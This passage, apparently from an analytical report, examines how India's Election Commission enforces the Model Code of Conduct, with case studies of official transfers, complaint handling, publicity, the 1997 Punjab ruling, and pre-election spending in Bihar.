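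Each national ministry names a senior official to send its requests to the Commission, and anything meant for the cabinet should go through the Cabinet Secretariat. In 2014 the Commission wanted at least 48 hours to reply. By April 2019 it wanted 72 hours, except for the most urgent matters. By then it had also returned about 70 letters from ministries unprocessed because they were in the wrong form or addressed to the commissioners.

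This procedure changes the calculation in the first section. For most rules, someone has to notice a breach and the Commission has to be brave enough to respond. When a department needs the Commission's permission, even a slow or timid Commission can block the decision by not answering.

But the procedure only works if the department asks. In 2004 the national government consulted the Election Commission about changing the subsidy for Muslim pilgrims' travel to Mecca, and postponed the decision on its advice. The same government did not consult the Election Commission before announcing, on 29 September that year, a national commission on disadvantaged groups within religious and linguistic minorities, shortly before two states voted. The Election Commission replied that the decision should have waited until polling day, 13 October, and that it hoped "such lapses would be avoided in future".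 In January 2017, before elections in five states, the Election Commission complained that the finance and defence ministries and NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, had taken decisions affecting those states without consulting it. Few of the officials involved can have been on election duty, so the Election Commission probably could not suspend them.

### Transfers, removals and retired officials

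Indian governments find it hard to dismiss civil servants, so they often discipline them by moving them to worse posts. During the code period, the Commission prevents this by banning all transfers of officers connected with the election, including transfers that the government ordered earlier but has not carried out. The government therefore can't move a collector to a remote district for refusing a minister's request, though it can do so once the election is over.

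The Commission also breaks up officials' local ties before elections. On 27 October 2026 it told Goa, Manipur, Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Uttarakhand, which vote in early 2027, to move officers who were serving in their home districts or had spent three of the last four years in the same district. The Hitavada's *EC orders transfer of some categories of officers linked to polls* (2026) lists the posts covered, from district election officers down to block development officers, and in the police from sub-inspectors up to inspectors general and some of their superiors. Doctors, teachers, engineers and staff at state headquarters are exempt. The states had until 30 November to report that they had complied, according to Hindustan Times' *EC orders transfer of officers in Goa, Manipur, Punjab, UP and Uttarakhand* (2026), which also reports that officer transfers had caused a political row in West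 Bengal and Tamil Nadu.

The Commission can also have officers at headquarters removed. On 18 March 2024, two days after announcing the general election, it ordered the removal of the home secretaries of Gujarat, Uttar Pradesh, Bihar, Jharkhand, Himachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand. A home secretary oversees a state's police, and the Commission objected that these officers also held posts in their chief ministers' offices. The same day it removed Rajeev Kumar, the police chief of West Bengal. Section 28A did not yet apply, because the first formal notification came only on 20 March, but the states complied anyway. In July, after the election, the West Bengal government gave Kumar his old job back.

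The Commission had acted even faster in Telangana on 3 December 2023. While officials were still counting the votes in the state election, the state's police chief, Anjani Kumar, visited Revanth Reddy, the Congress leader who was about to become chief minister. The Commission suspended Kumar that day and lifted the suspension within two weeks. In March 2021 it removed one of its observers in West Bengal and told the officer to leave the constituency by 3 p.m. that day. The disciplinary case ended in a warning.

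The Commission can thus remove an official from a post within hours, but it has much less say over the rest of that person's career. Rajeev Kumar's return suggests that an officer who loses a post during an election may soon regain it. Anjani Kumar's visit shows that officials also think about who will govern after the election. In a close contest, they may not want to be seen helping either party, but they have less reason for caution if they expect the party in power to win easily.

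To keep ministers from putting pressure on election staff, the Commission restricts contact between them. Ministers may not summon election officers for official discussions, except about emergencies such as a natural disaster or a breakdown of law and order. An official who meets a minister who is privately visiting a constituency during the election commits misconduct under the service rules. Ministers also may not hold video calls with officials, except that after a major disaster a minister may hold one if the Chief Electoral Officer approves it, it is recorded and it gets no publicity.

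These rules did not cover the retired officials whom state governments employ, often as advisers, so a retired official could call meetings that ministers were barred from calling. The Hitavada reports that complaints about such meetings prompted the directive of 9 November 2026, which also bars video conferences with election officers. According to Business Standard's *EC extends Model Code of Conduct curbs to retired officials hired* (2026), the directive also covers other people whom state governments engage.

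The Election Commission of India's new neutrality rule for retired officials mostly repeats earlier wording. IANS's *ECI tightens political neutrality rules for retired officials ahead of 2027 Assembly* (2026) quotes the Commission's standing instruction that government employees must not "lend their names, official position or authority" to help one side, which dates back at least to a 1984 letter. The new rule may be harder to enforce than the old one. The Commission can suspend a serving officer or send one back to their home service with a bad report, but a retired official working as an adviser has no home service and no promotion to lose. The Commission could ask the state government to end the adviser's contract, but that government wanted the adviser and may be reluctant to do so.

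### Public projects in the month of an election

The best statistical evidence that governments hold back comes from a study of campaign finance. In *Quid Pro Quo*, Kapur and Vaishnav (2011) argue that Indian builders secretly fund election campaigns and run short of cash as a result. They found that cement consumption fell by 12 per cent in the month of a state election. Consumption could also have fallen because businesses were waiting to see who won, so Kapur and Vaishnav counted new investment projects, reasoning that nervous firms would announce fewer of them.

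The monthly counts came from CAPEX, a database run by the Centre for Monitoring Indian Economy, a private research firm, and covered India's 17 largest states from April 1995 to March 2010. The model compared election months with other months, adjusting for nationwide changes over time and each state's seasonal pattern. Because the Model Code restricts governments but not private firms, Kapur and Vaishnav also ran the test separately for public and private projects.

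| New projects announced | Coefficient for the election month | z-statistic | Implied change | State-months in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.29 | −2.09 | −25% | 2,856 |
| Public | −0.79 | −2.76 | −55% | 1,863 |
| Private | −0.05 | −0.31 | −5% | 1,863 |

The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so −0.79 means that announcements fell to about 45 per cent (e^−0.79) of their usual level. The fall in public projects is statistically significant at the 1 per cent level, while the private figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kapur and Vaishnav do not report a test of this difference. The gap is 0.74, with a standard error of about 0.33 if the estimates are independent, and would be unlikely to arise by chance.

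The effect is small in absolute terms. Kapur and Vaishnav (2011) report an average of 1.82 public projects per state per month in *Online Appendix to Working Paper 276*, so the fall amounts to about one project. They could separate public from private projects in only 2,021 of the 3,060 state-months.

Kapur and Vaishnav attribute the fall in public projects to the Model Code, but this is their interpretation of a single result, and they did not measure enforcement. Ministers busy campaigning and officials busy running an election might also announce fewer projects. Public announcements also did not rebound in the six months after an election, as they should have if governments had only postponed them, though a new government may need time to choose its own projects, which would hide a rebound. The Model Code usually takes effect more than a month before the first vote, yet the coefficient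 for the month before the election is only −0.14 and not significant. A rush of projects just before the election was announced might explain this, but monthly figures can't show whether it happened.

All the data come from after 1991, when the Commission had already become stricter, so there is no earlier period for comparison. The cement figure is not evidence for or against an effect of the Model Code. As Kapur and Vaishnav point out, the Model Code does not stop existing projects, and a firm needed 158 days on average to get a construction permit, so a ban on new announcements could hardly reduce cement use in the same month.

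### A speech needs nobody's signature

A politician who wants to insult a rival or appeal to religious feeling needs no paperwork, budget or approval. Organisers must deal with the police over rallies, but the police do not see the speech beforehand, and nobody can undo it afterwards. The Commission can only respond to it or appeal for restraint in general terms, as it did in May 2023 with an instruction on the "plummeting level of public discourse". Television advertisements are an exception, because they reach the audience through a broadcaster. This makes it possible to require parties to have them certified by a committee before broadcast.

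This may explain why the rules on government conduct seem better kept than those on speech. The difference may not be real, because nobody has counted breaches of either kind against the number of opportunities. Offensive speeches make the news, but an improper approval may never become public. We know about the breaches of 2004 and 2017 largely because the Commission published its own letters.

The difference may have other causes. Government decisions leave written records, whereas people can argue for days about what a speaker meant. Supporters may cheer an offensive speech but are less likely to care whether a road project starts in April or June. A government also loses less by delaying a project than a campaigner does by staying silent. Every party that expects to spend time in opposition wants limits on how governments use their powers, while many parties gain from harsh language.

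The Telangana case helps separate these explanations, because T. Harish Rao's payment and his announcement of it involved the same minister, scheme and week. The Commission stopped the payment, which officials had to carry out, but Rao needed no one else to make the announcement and did so despite the Commission's conditions. Part VII covers both acts, so the difference can't simply be that politicians respect rules on government conduct more than rules on speech.

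A 2017 case suggests the same. The Model Code took effect in five states on 4 January, and that day the Commission told governments to remove references to ministers from official websites. On 11 February, the day Uttar Pradesh began voting, the Commission was still asking the national government to take the prime minister's photograph off a housing scheme's website, which people in that state were using to register. The rule was clear and anyone could see the breach. Keeping the photograph up also took an official's cooperation, but the staff who ran the site worked for a national ministry, not for the Commission.

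## Complaints and publicity

The Commission usually learns of an offensive speech or an illegal poster only afterwards and relies heavily on other people to report such breaches.

In March 2024 Dilip Ghosh, a BJP member of Parliament from West Bengal, told reporters that the state's chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, claimed to be a daughter of whichever state she visited and should decide who her father was. Banerjee's party, the Trinamool Congress, complained to the Election Commission of India on 26 March. The Commission sent Ghosh a notice the next day, and he replied the day after. In an order on 1 April, the Commission called the remark "a low-level personal attack", censured Ghosh and warned him to be careful for the rest of the code period. It also asked the BJP's president to tell the party's other campaigners to avoid such remarks.

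Other cases against leading politicians went through the same steps at very different speeds:

| Accused (2024) | Complaint | Notice | Reply | Order | Days from complaint to order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilip Ghosh, BJP | 26 March | 27 March | 28 March | 1 April | 6 | Censure |
| K. Chandrasekhar Rao, BRS | 6 April | 16 April | 23 April | 1 May | 25 | 48-hour campaign ban |
| Abhijit Gangopadhyay, BJP | 16 May | 17 May | 20 May | 21 May | 5 | Censure and 24-hour campaign ban |

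The dates for Chandrasekhar Rao come from a timeline in the Deccan Chronicle. The Commission took ten days to send him a notice. The state's Chief Electoral Officer may have been preparing the factual report that the Commission later relied on during that time. The Commission gave him two days to answer, his party asked for another week, and the Commission then took eight more days to decide.

The case over Gangopadhyay's remarks about Banerjee moved faster because his constituency was about to vote. The Trinamool had asked for criminal proceedings and a complete ban on his campaigning, according to Deccan Herald. He was banned for 24 hours, about half of his remaining campaign time.

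The Commission's three members reviewed pending cases every day at noon during that election, but they had no deadline for deciding them. Factly's *More than 400 Major MCC Related Complaints Filed by Political Parties* (2024) criticised the delays between complaint and action and called for a detailed procedure. Some complaints produce no response until the election is over. Jagdeep Chhokar, a founder of the election-reform group Association for Democratic Reforms, and three others complained about a speech by Amit Shah during the 2022 Gujarat state election. Chhokar told Scroll that the Commission replied a month after the election, saying it had found no violation.

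### Rivals as monitors

Rival parties are good at finding breaches because they gain from exposing them. Their workers in most constituencies already follow what the other side says, at no cost to the Commission. The parties also know the Model Code well, since it binds them too. In the first two months of the 2024 election, the Commission issued seven orders against named politicians, at least six of them after complaints from rival parties.

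But parties also gain from accusing a rival who has done nothing wrong, or nothing that matters. Suppose one in five of a politician's speeches breaks the rules, and a rival party complains about nine in ten of those and three in ten of the rest. Out of 100 speeches, it would file 18 sound complaints and 24 unsound ones, so most of its complaints would be wrong. If failed complaints hurt the party, and it therefore complained about only one in ten of the harmless speeches, it would file 8 unsound complaints, and about 69 per cent of its complaints would be sound. The Commission has to read the unsound complaints too, which leaves less time for each one.

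Parties can also use a complaint as campaign material, whatever the Commission decides. In May 2024 the opposition wrote to the Commission accusing Prime Minister Narendra Modi of "unchecked and brazen" violations, and Dawn's *India poll watchdog’s inaction lets PM Modi commit ‘brazen’ violations, opposition says* (2024) reported the accusation outside India.

Parties often answer one complaint with another. On the day the Trinamool complained about Ghosh, the BJP complained about a Congress official, Supriya Shrinate, over a post about one of its candidates, the actress Kangana Ranaut. The Election Commission of India sent Shrinate a notice the next day and censured her, as it did Ghosh. Chandrasekhar Rao's ban followed a Congress complaint. The Commission then sent a notice to Telangana's Congress chief minister for remarks about Rao, according to The News Minute's *Election Commission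 issues notice over Revanth Reddy’s ‘derogatory’ remarks against KCR*. Such retaliation can be useful if both sides broke the rules, but it also gives each party a reason to keep quiet about practices it uses itself, which may be the ones voters most need to hear about.

### What the 2024 figures count

Citizens can report breaches themselves through cVIGIL, a phone app the Commission launched in 2018. Users photograph or film the breach in the app, which records the location, and they can stay anonymous. The report goes to a district control room, which sends a squad to investigate. The squad reports back within 30 minutes, according to Onmanorama's *cVIGIL records 1,07,202 complaints over election code breaches in Kerala* (2024). District officials act on what they can and pass the rest to the state's Chief Electoral Officer.

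The Commission promises to deal with each report within 100 minutes. In the 2024 general election, it had received 424,317 reports by 15 May, closed all but 409 and met the deadline in about 89 per cent of cases, according to the Election Commission of India's *Citizens join big time with EC to check electoral malpractices* (2024). The 2019 election produced about 142,000 reports. In the state elections of spring 2026, the Commission had resolved 310,393 complaints by mid-April, 96 per cent of them on time, according to Babushahi's *Political Parties to remove fake content on social media platforms* (2026).

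The 2024 total gives a misleading impression of the whole country, because about half of it came from one state. Kerala, which has under 3 per cent of India's population, had sent in 209,661 reports by 20 April. Kerala Kaumudi's *More than two lakh cases registered in Kerala; fast action on cases* breaks them down by subject:

| Subject of report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised posters and banners | 183,842 | 87.7% |
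| Defacement of property | 10,999 | 5.2% |
| Posters without the required information | 4,446 | 2.1% |
| Display of weapons | 150 | 0.07% |
| Money, liquor or gifts | 107 | 0.05% |
| Hate speech | 39 | 0.02% |
| Paid news (coverage that a candidate secretly buys) | 3 | 0.001% |

Posters also made up most of the national total early in the campaign. On 29 March the Election Commission of India's *ECI’s C-Vigil app a big hit with voters* (2024) put hoardings and banners at 73 per cent of all reports and counted only about 1,400 about money, gifts or liquor. Scroll's *89% of poll code complaints received on Cvigil app resolved* gives national figures for mid-May of 324,228 reports about cash, liquor and freebies and 14,022 about posters. These labels can't be right, since Kerala alone had reported far more than 14,022 posters by April. The 324,228 reports were probably about posters, because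 they make up 76 per cent of the total, close to the share for posters in March.

Closing a report about a poster usually means that a squad has checked the report and taken the poster down, so fewer voters will see it. In the formula from the first section, quick removal lowers B, the gain from the breach, but does not raise S, the cost of a heavier sanction. The party can put up another poster the next day.

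"Action taken" also includes deciding that nothing was wrong. By 20 April, officials in Kerala had rejected 3,083 reports as having no factual basis. On 14 May the Commission listed only 353 reports nationwide as not acted on, so it must have counted most of the Kerala rejections as action. In the Delhi state election of 2025, squads found 5,216 of 5,920 reports correct and 696 (about 12 per cent) untrue, according to *CVigil App Delivers Outstanding Results in Delhi Election 2025* (Office of the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, 2025). The app can still cause trouble for powerful people. During that election, a squad went to the Delhi residence of Punjab's chief minister in response to a report, according to Millennium Post.

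The figures for complaints by parties are much smaller and harder to interpret. The Election Commission of India's *Commission’s second Suo motu report on two month’s enforcement of MCC* (2024) counts about 425 major complaints by 14 May, of which 170 came from the Congress, 95 from the BJP and 160 from others. In 400 cases, or 94 per cent, the Commission had taken action "(or matter disposed)". The pending cases included complaints by the Congress and the BJP about divisive speeches by each other's top campaigners. The Commission had sent notices about these speeches to the two party presidents.

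The Commission did not say how many of the 400 complaints led to a sanction, but its publications allow a rough estimate. The Election Commission of India's *Updates From ECI* lists seven orders against named politicians by 14 May, less than 2 per cent of the 425 complaints. The two-month report also describes about nine police cases. Even if all of these had started with a party's complaint, the orders and police cases would total 16, or about 4 per cent. The true share could be higher, because the Commission said it was describing only some of its actions.

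Other complaints had real effects without any penalty for a politician. After the Congress alleged that people had captured a polling booth in Gujarat, the Commission ordered a new vote there and suspended the polling and police staff. Its list of actions also includes telling Delhi's election office to reconsider a campaign song by the Aam Aadmi Party, which may have pleased the party but punished nobody.

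The Election Commission of India's *ECI states position on enforcement of MCC during first month* (2024) reports that the Commission acted on 38 of the BJP's 51 complaints (75 per cent), 51 of the Congress's 59 (86 per cent) and 80 of the 90 from other parties (89 per cent). These rates don't suggest that the Commission favoured the BJP, the party in power, but they count a censure and a routine instruction to officials equally. They also don't show whether one party's complaints were stronger than another's.

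Complainants outside the parties had less success with speeches. SabrangIndia's *LAPRI files 37 complaints to authorities as on 12 May* covers a Bangalore research institute's complaints about hate speech, disinformation and religious appeals. Of the 37, 19 had led to no action and 5 to police cases. These figures are the institute's own, and some of the complaints may have been weak.

The cVIGIL app accepts only pictures taken on the spot. This keeps out old or forwarded images, but it also means that someone who sees an offensive speech on television can't report it through the app. Scroll found in May 2024 that the app froze on its opening screen, though it must have worked on many phones, because hundreds of thousands of reports were getting through. Scroll's reporter instead complained about a BJP video through the Commission's general grievance website. The next day the website marked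 the complaint "resolved", with advice to file it on the Karnataka election office's site, where the complaints link led back to the first website.

The two main channels therefore catch different breaches. Citizens with phones catch posters and other things that stay in one place, while parties catch insults by well-known opponents and bias among officials. Both are likely to miss a quiet cash payment or an improper approval that a department never announces.

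### When publicity helps the offender

The Commission's public orders are also meant to shame offenders, but Mayawati tried to benefit from the publicity around her 48-hour ban in April 2019. Her party draws much of its support from Dalits, the communities at the bottom of the Hindu caste system. She asked people to turn out in large numbers "and be my voice", according to Scroll. She also promised that if her party entered national government, it would pay the ban back "with interest".

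After the ban ended, she told a rally in Bihar that the Commission had an "anti-Dalit mindset" and had kept her out of Agra, which she called the capital of Dalits. The Hindu reported her saying that the right reply would be to elect her party's candidates. Her offence had been an appeal to Muslims, so her complaint about caste changed the subject. Muralidharan (2019), in *In the name of caste, soldiers and faith*, thought this put her on safer ground. Her complaint is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's decision to ban Adityanath, a BJP chief minister, for a day longer than her.

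Adityanath also stayed in the news during his ban, by visiting temples and eating lunch at a Dalit family's home in Ayodhya. Mayawati complained that the television coverage was winning him votes, according to Scroll. No one seems to have studied whether either politician's response affected votes, so these cases show only that a ban can give the offender new material for publicity.

Condemning a speech can also spread it. In its order against Ghosh, the Commission noted that news channels had already broadcast his remark widely, then printed it in the original and in English translation. A video of Gangopadhyay's remarks had gone viral before his ban, according to The News Minute's *Demeaning remarks against Bengal CM*. By then the order could expose only a few more people to the remarks, and it would also tell those who had seen the video that the Commission disapproved. The risk is greater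 when few people have heard a remark, since others may first learn of it from the order.

Publicity may have worked better in the past. In the 1990s, Seshan had election events filmed and made breaches public, which shamed some politicians. Sen (2019), in *New Lows in the Indian General Election Campaign*, says that such publicity seems to have had little impact recently.

Naming an offender harms that person only if the audience cares about the rule, believes the enforcer and can act on what it learns. Many of a politician's own supporters may not care about an insult to a rival. A survey by the Centre for the Study of Developing Societies, which Scroll cites, found that the share of Indians who trusted the Commission to a "great extent" fell from 51 to 28 per cent in the five years to 2024. Voters who disapproved of Mayawati's speech could only vote against her party's local candidates,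 because she did not run in 2019.

### How voters respond to published misconduct

The best evidence that publicity can hurt a politician comes from Brazil. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities at random, auditing how they had spent federal money, and releasing the results to the public and the media. Ferraz and Finan (2006), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared municipalities whose audits came out before the 2004 municipal elections with those whose audits came out afterwards. The sample covered 373 municipalities, according to J-PAL's *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil*.

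To isolate the effect of publicity, Ferraz and Finan compared mayors whose voters could read the audit findings before the election with mayors who had the same level of reported corruption but whose voters could not. Comparing corrupt mayors with honest ones would not have shown this effect, because the two groups probably differ in many other ways. The audits cut a mayor's chance of re-election by about 20 per cent, for example from 50 to 40 per cent. The effect was stronger in places with a local radio station, which suggests that it came from voters hearing the news.

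Later experiments were much less encouraging. In *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) combined six coordinated field experiments with a preregistered analysis and found no overall effect of information campaigns on how people voted. In a chapter from the same project, Dunning and others report that voters learned a little from the information, but it did not appear to change what they thought of the candidates. The estimated effect on votes was close to zero and quite precise.

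Another meta-analysis, *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (2020), covers experiments that told voters about corruption. Corrupt candidates lost no vote share on average in field experiments, which use real elections, but lost about 32 percentage points in survey experiments, which ask people how they would vote. Part of the gap probably arises because survey respondents want to give a respectable answer. Some field experiments may also have underestimated the effect because the information was weak or never reached the intended voters.

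These results don't necessarily contradict the Brazilian study. Local radio could reach a whole town with a specific official finding, and the mayor's opponents could repeat it throughout the campaign, whereas a leaflet from researchers is easier to ignore. But the experiments suggest that voters may not punish a politician even when they have received the facts or told a pollster they would.

The Commission's orders share some of the advantages of the Brazilian audits, since they come from an official body and get plenty of news coverage. But a mayor who misuses public money harms the mayor's own supporters too, whereas an insult to a rival may please the speaker's side. The Brazilian government also chose its targets by lottery, while the Commission usually acts on complaints from political opponents. A mayor could hardly claim that a lottery was biased against a particular community, but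 Mayawati could say that about an order that officials had chosen to issue against her.

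## Timing: a short period with a known start

The Commission can shame or restrain a government under the Model Code only for what it does during the code period. The start date therefore matters a great deal, and the national government and the Commission disagreed through the 1990s about when it should be.

An Indian election has two possible starting points. The Commission first announces the schedule. Days or weeks later the President, or the governor in a state election, opens nominations by issuing a notification under the 1951 Act. The Act then requires at least 24 days before the vote: seven for nominations, one for checking them, two for withdrawals and fourteen for the campaign. Governments wanted the Model Code to apply from the notification, which the courts had treated as the legal start of an election. The Commission applied it from the announcement, because a government that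 knew the polling date could otherwise hand out benefits before the notification.

### The Punjab case

The dispute came to court over a state election in Punjab. The state's Congress government announced a set of welfare schemes at a conference on 22 December 1996 and planned to start some of them on 1 January. On 30 December the Commission announced the election and told the state by fax that the Model Code now applied. The notification was not due until 13 January, and voting took place on 7 February. If the Model Code had started with the notification, it would have covered only 25 of the 39 days between the announcement and the vote, and the government could have launched its schemes on 1 January.

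Harbans Singh Jalal, a former state legislator, asked the Punjab-Haryana High Court to quash the Commission's instructions. The court's *Harbans Singh Jalal, Ex-Mla vs Union Of India* (1997) records that he had once run the farmers' wing of the opposition Shiromani Akali Dal. By his own account, leaders of the party had asked the Commission to stop the schemes.

The national government supported his argument, telling the court that "no legal consequences would follow from the breach" of the Model Code and that governments, unlike parties, had played no part in drawing it up. The state government agreed that the Commission had no authority before the notification, but said it had fully complied out of respect for a constitutional body. On 10 January, while the case was pending, the judges refused to suspend the Model Code, according to Business Standard's *Punjab Hc Refuses To Stay Poll Code*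 (1997).

The election was long over when the High Court ruled on 27 May, but both sides still wanted an answer. The Supreme Court had said several times that an election begins with the notification. But the High Court judges pointed out that one of those decisions had quoted an English legal encyclopaedia, which says that for some purposes an election begins earlier, once the contest is "reasonably imminent". They also cited a 1968 Supreme Court judgment that called it "an evil practice" to arrange public spending in constituencies on the eve of an election. They reasoned that the "eve" must come before the notification, because the election is already under way once the notification is issued. Article 324 made the Commission responsible for fair elections and the Model Code contradicted no statute, so the Commission could direct governments to follow it from the day of the announcement.

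The court did not decide what the Commission could do to a government that ignored such a direction, since Punjab had obeyed. The court also defended the gap before the notification as reasonably short, putting it at more than three weeks, although the dates in the judgment are 14 days apart.

The national government appealed to the Supreme Court, and the two sides settled on 16 April 2001. The government accepted the announcement as the starting point, and the Commission agreed that it would not normally announce an election more than three weeks before the notification. Without that limit, the Commission could have frozen new spending for months. Three weeks plus the legal minimum of 24 days between notification and voting comes to about 45 days before the earliest possible vote. The period can be longer when voting is spread out. In 2024 the first notification followed only four days after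 the announcement, but seven rounds of voting kept the Model Code in force from mid-March until early June.

### Should the Model Code become law?

The settlement fixed the start date but left the Model Code without statutory force. According to the Punjab-Haryana High Court, the Commission had suggested a law on ministers' discretionary grants after the 1968 judgment. The national government preferred a convention that ministers would ordinarily spend nothing from these grants in the three months before polling. Goswami's failed 1990 bill would have gone much further and criminalized the main abuses in Part VII. By about 2000, the Commission opposed a statute because it thought courts would rule too late.

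In 2013 a parliamentary committee took the opposite view and recommended adding the Model Code to the 1951 Act. It observed that most of the provisions already had counterparts in existing laws. A statute would add little to those provisions, which include the rules on bribery and religious hatred. It would mainly affect Part VII, where most of the rules have no counterpart in existing law.

Under a statute like Goswami's, T. Harish Rao's announcement of the Telangana farm payment could itself have been an offence, with no need to prove that he had disobeyed a particular officer's order. That would remove the defect that ruined so many prosecutions under section 188. A two-year sentence, the maximum in Goswami's bill, would also disqualify a politician from standing for election. S in the formula from the first section would rise sharply.

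The trial, however, would have started after the vote. Rao's party lost that election to the Congress, so police under the new government would have been investigating a leader of the defeated party. Ministers who expected to win could hope that their own police would be slow to investigate them. Making these breaches grounds for an election petition would avoid relying on the police, but petitions also come after the vote, and they can unseat only individual winners even though a cash payment helps a whole party.

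A statute could also weaken the Commission. Under *Mohinder Singh Gill*, it must follow any existing election law. If Parliament prescribed a fine for misusing office, a banned politician could argue that the Commission no longer had the power to impose a campaign ban for the same act. Parliament could prevent this by listing the Commission's powers in the statute, which would also settle the doubts about paragraph 16A. The Commission would still lose some flexibility. It extended its rules to retired officials by letter, but it would have had to wait for Parliament to amend a criminal statute.

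Special tribunals could partly answer the Commission's objection about delay. In the three 2024 cases described earlier, the Commission took five to 25 days to decide, so a tribunal with a seven-day deadline would not necessarily be slower. A tribunal could suspend a payment, order an advertisement off the air or confirm a short campaign ban. The losing side could still go to a High Court, because the Supreme Court held in *L. Chandra Kumar* (1997) that Parliament cannot remove the High Courts' power to review tribunals, but an order that took effect at once would stay in force unless a judge suspended it.

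A tribunal could not send a minister to prison in seven days, though. A criminal defendant needs time to see the evidence, call witnesses and appeal, and whoever appointed the tribunal could abuse a system that skipped those steps. The Commission's argument is therefore convincing against relying on criminal trials, but much weaker against a law that gives quick civil orders a firm legal basis. The best design would probably let the Commission act first and have a tribunal review its order within days. But Parliament would have to pass such a law, and the party in power, which the law would restrict most, usually controls Parliament.

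### The rush before the announcement

The Model Code does not restrict what a government does the day before it takes effect, and a statute with the same start date would not either. Ministers can also roughly predict the start date, because an ordinary general election must take place within the six months before the legislature's term ends, and parties watch closely for hints about the schedule. The Commission chooses the exact date, which raises separate suspicions of bias, but a government can plan ahead without knowing the exact date.

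On 7 March 2024 the national cabinet extended by a year a subsidy of 300 rupees per cooking-gas cylinder for poor households, at a cost of about 120 billion rupees. On 8 March Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a cut of 100 rupees in the price of a cylinder, and on 14 March the petroleum minister announced a cut of two rupees a litre for petrol and diesel. The Commission announced the general election on 16 March.

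Some of this may not have been electioneering. The gas subsidy would have expired at the end of March, so the cabinet had to decide around then anyway. The timing of the fuel cut is harder to explain, since pump prices had barely moved for almost two years. But oil companies' costs also change, and the timing alone doesn't prove a motive.

### Bihar's payments to women

The eastern state of Bihar is a clearer example, because one scheme paid voters both before and after the start date. In 2025 the government of Nitish Kumar, an ally of the BJP, began giving one woman in each family 10,000 rupees (a little over 110 US dollars) to start a small business. Women who used the money well could later receive up to 200,000 rupees more. According to Deccan Herald (2025), the state cabinet approved the scheme on 29 August, 38 days before the Commission announced the state election.

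| Date in 2025 | What happened | Women paid | Sum in rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September | Modi launched the scheme | 7.5 million | 75 billion |
| 3 October | Kumar released more money | 2.5 million | 25 billion |
| 6 October | Kumar released a third instalment; the Commission announced the election | 2.1 million | 21 billion |
| 17, 24 and 31 October | Further payments, according to an opposition complaint | No separate figures | No separate figures |
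| 6 November | First day of voting | | |
| 7 November | Another payment due, according to the complaint | No figure | No figure |
| 11 November | Second day of voting | | |

The September figures come from PMIndia's *PM to Launch Bihar’s Mukhyamantri Mahila Rojgar Yojana on September 26*, and the 3 October figures come from News On AIR's *Bihar CM Nitish Kumar releases ₹2,500 crore to 25 lakh women* (2025). Free Press Journal's *Bihar CM Nitish Kumar Transfers 3rd installment ₹10,000 Each* (2025) describes the third payment, which Kumar made at his official residence. That payment brought the total number of recipients to 12.1 million women.

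Deccan Herald expected a further transfer in October to bring the total to 12.5 million women and 125 billion rupees. On that estimate, 80 per cent of recipients had been paid before the day of the announcement, and about 97 per cent by the end of that day. An immediate order from the Commission to stop all further payments would therefore have affected only a small minority.

Manoj Jha, a member of Parliament from the opposition Rashtriya Janata Dal, still wanted the Commission to act on the rest. In his complaint, quoted in The Sunday Guardian (2025), he called the October payments a "brazen violation" and listed the one due on 7 November, four days before the second day of voting. *Bihar's Rs 10,000 scheme doesn't violate poll code* (Mishra, 2025) reports that unnamed officials rejected the accusation, saying the scheme had begun before the Model Code took effect. Deccan Herald likewise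 said the payments followed a "pre-approved schedule" and that the state would hold no official events around them.

The defence has some merit, because Part VII forbids ministers to announce new grants, and stopping every existing benefit for weeks would hurt people who depend on it. But on this reading, "ongoing" covers a scheme that began paying ten days before the announcement as well as a pension that a widow has drawn for ten years. A government can therefore have a campaign gift treated as an existing programme by making the first payment before the announcement.

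It also matters whether new people could join. Jan Suraaj, a new political party, later argued in the Supreme Court that the state had allowed new registrations during the code period, according to Business Today (2026). If so, women who registered after 6 October received a new benefit, even though the scheme was older. Limiting payments to people already on the list on the day of the announcement would prevent this, although a government could still enrol as many people as possible beforehand.

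The Commission stopped the November 2023 instalment of Telangana's farm payment, although that scheme was years old, while payments continued in Bihar under a scheme less than six weeks old. Bihar's treatment looks odd by comparison, but the cases differ because Rao had broken the Commission's condition on publicity in Telangana. The comparison suggests that payments are more likely to continue if a state makes them quietly on a fixed schedule than if its minister boasts about them. The lack of a ceremony may not matter much to a voter who has just received 10,000 rupees.

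Jan Suraaj's case also supports the Commission's old argument about courts. LiveLaw's *Jan Suraaj Party Moves Supreme Court Challenging Bihar Elections* reports that the party asked the Supreme Court to declare the enrolment of new recipients illegal and order a fresh election. The party had contested 242 of the 243 seats and won none. On 6 February 2026, almost three months after the vote, the court refused to hear the case, according to ThePrint's *SC declines to entertain Jan Suraaj’s plea challenging 2025 Bihar Assembly elections*. Verdictum reported that the party withdrew the case with permission to try the High Court.

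The petition also asked for guidelines on welfare schemes that governments announce before an election schedule is released, according to The Wire (2026). Such guidelines would address the larger problem, since most of the Bihar money went out before the Model Code applied. Basic facts about the later payments were still in dispute that month. A petition before the Patna High Court (2026) asked the state to disclose the date of each instalment and who had allowed payments to continue during the election.

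### Rural roads

A study of India's rural roads programme covers far more elections than the evidence from a few busy weeks in 2024 and one state's cash scheme, which can't show how common early spending is. The programme began in December 2000 and aimed to connect villages that had no all-weather road. The national government paid for construction and approved the plans, while the states hired builders and managed the work. Population thresholds determined which villages qualified, so politicians had less room to choose than in most programmes, but members of state assemblies could still comment on the plans and lobby officials.

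In *Elections and Rural Road Construction* (2024), Basistha, Dhillon and Roy Chaudhuri used official records of about 150,000 roads in 18 states from April 2000 to March 2013. They matched each road to a village and then to a state assembly constituency. The records include the dates when the national government sanctioned each road (gave its final approval), the state awarded the contract and the builder finished.

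For each constituency, they compared later years of the five-year term with the first, adjusting for changes that affected the whole country in a given year. States vote in different years, which helps separate the effect of elections from a national boom in road building. To avoid distortion from governments that call early elections when things are going well, Basistha and colleagues counted the years to the next scheduled election. The main results, per constituency, were:

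| Stage | Average roads a year | Year with the largest rise | Extra roads compared with the first year | Rise relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned | 4.8 | Fourth | 1.59 | 33% |
| Contract awarded | 4.35 | Fourth | 1.55 | 36% |
| Completed | 3.54 | Fifth | 0.96 | 27% |
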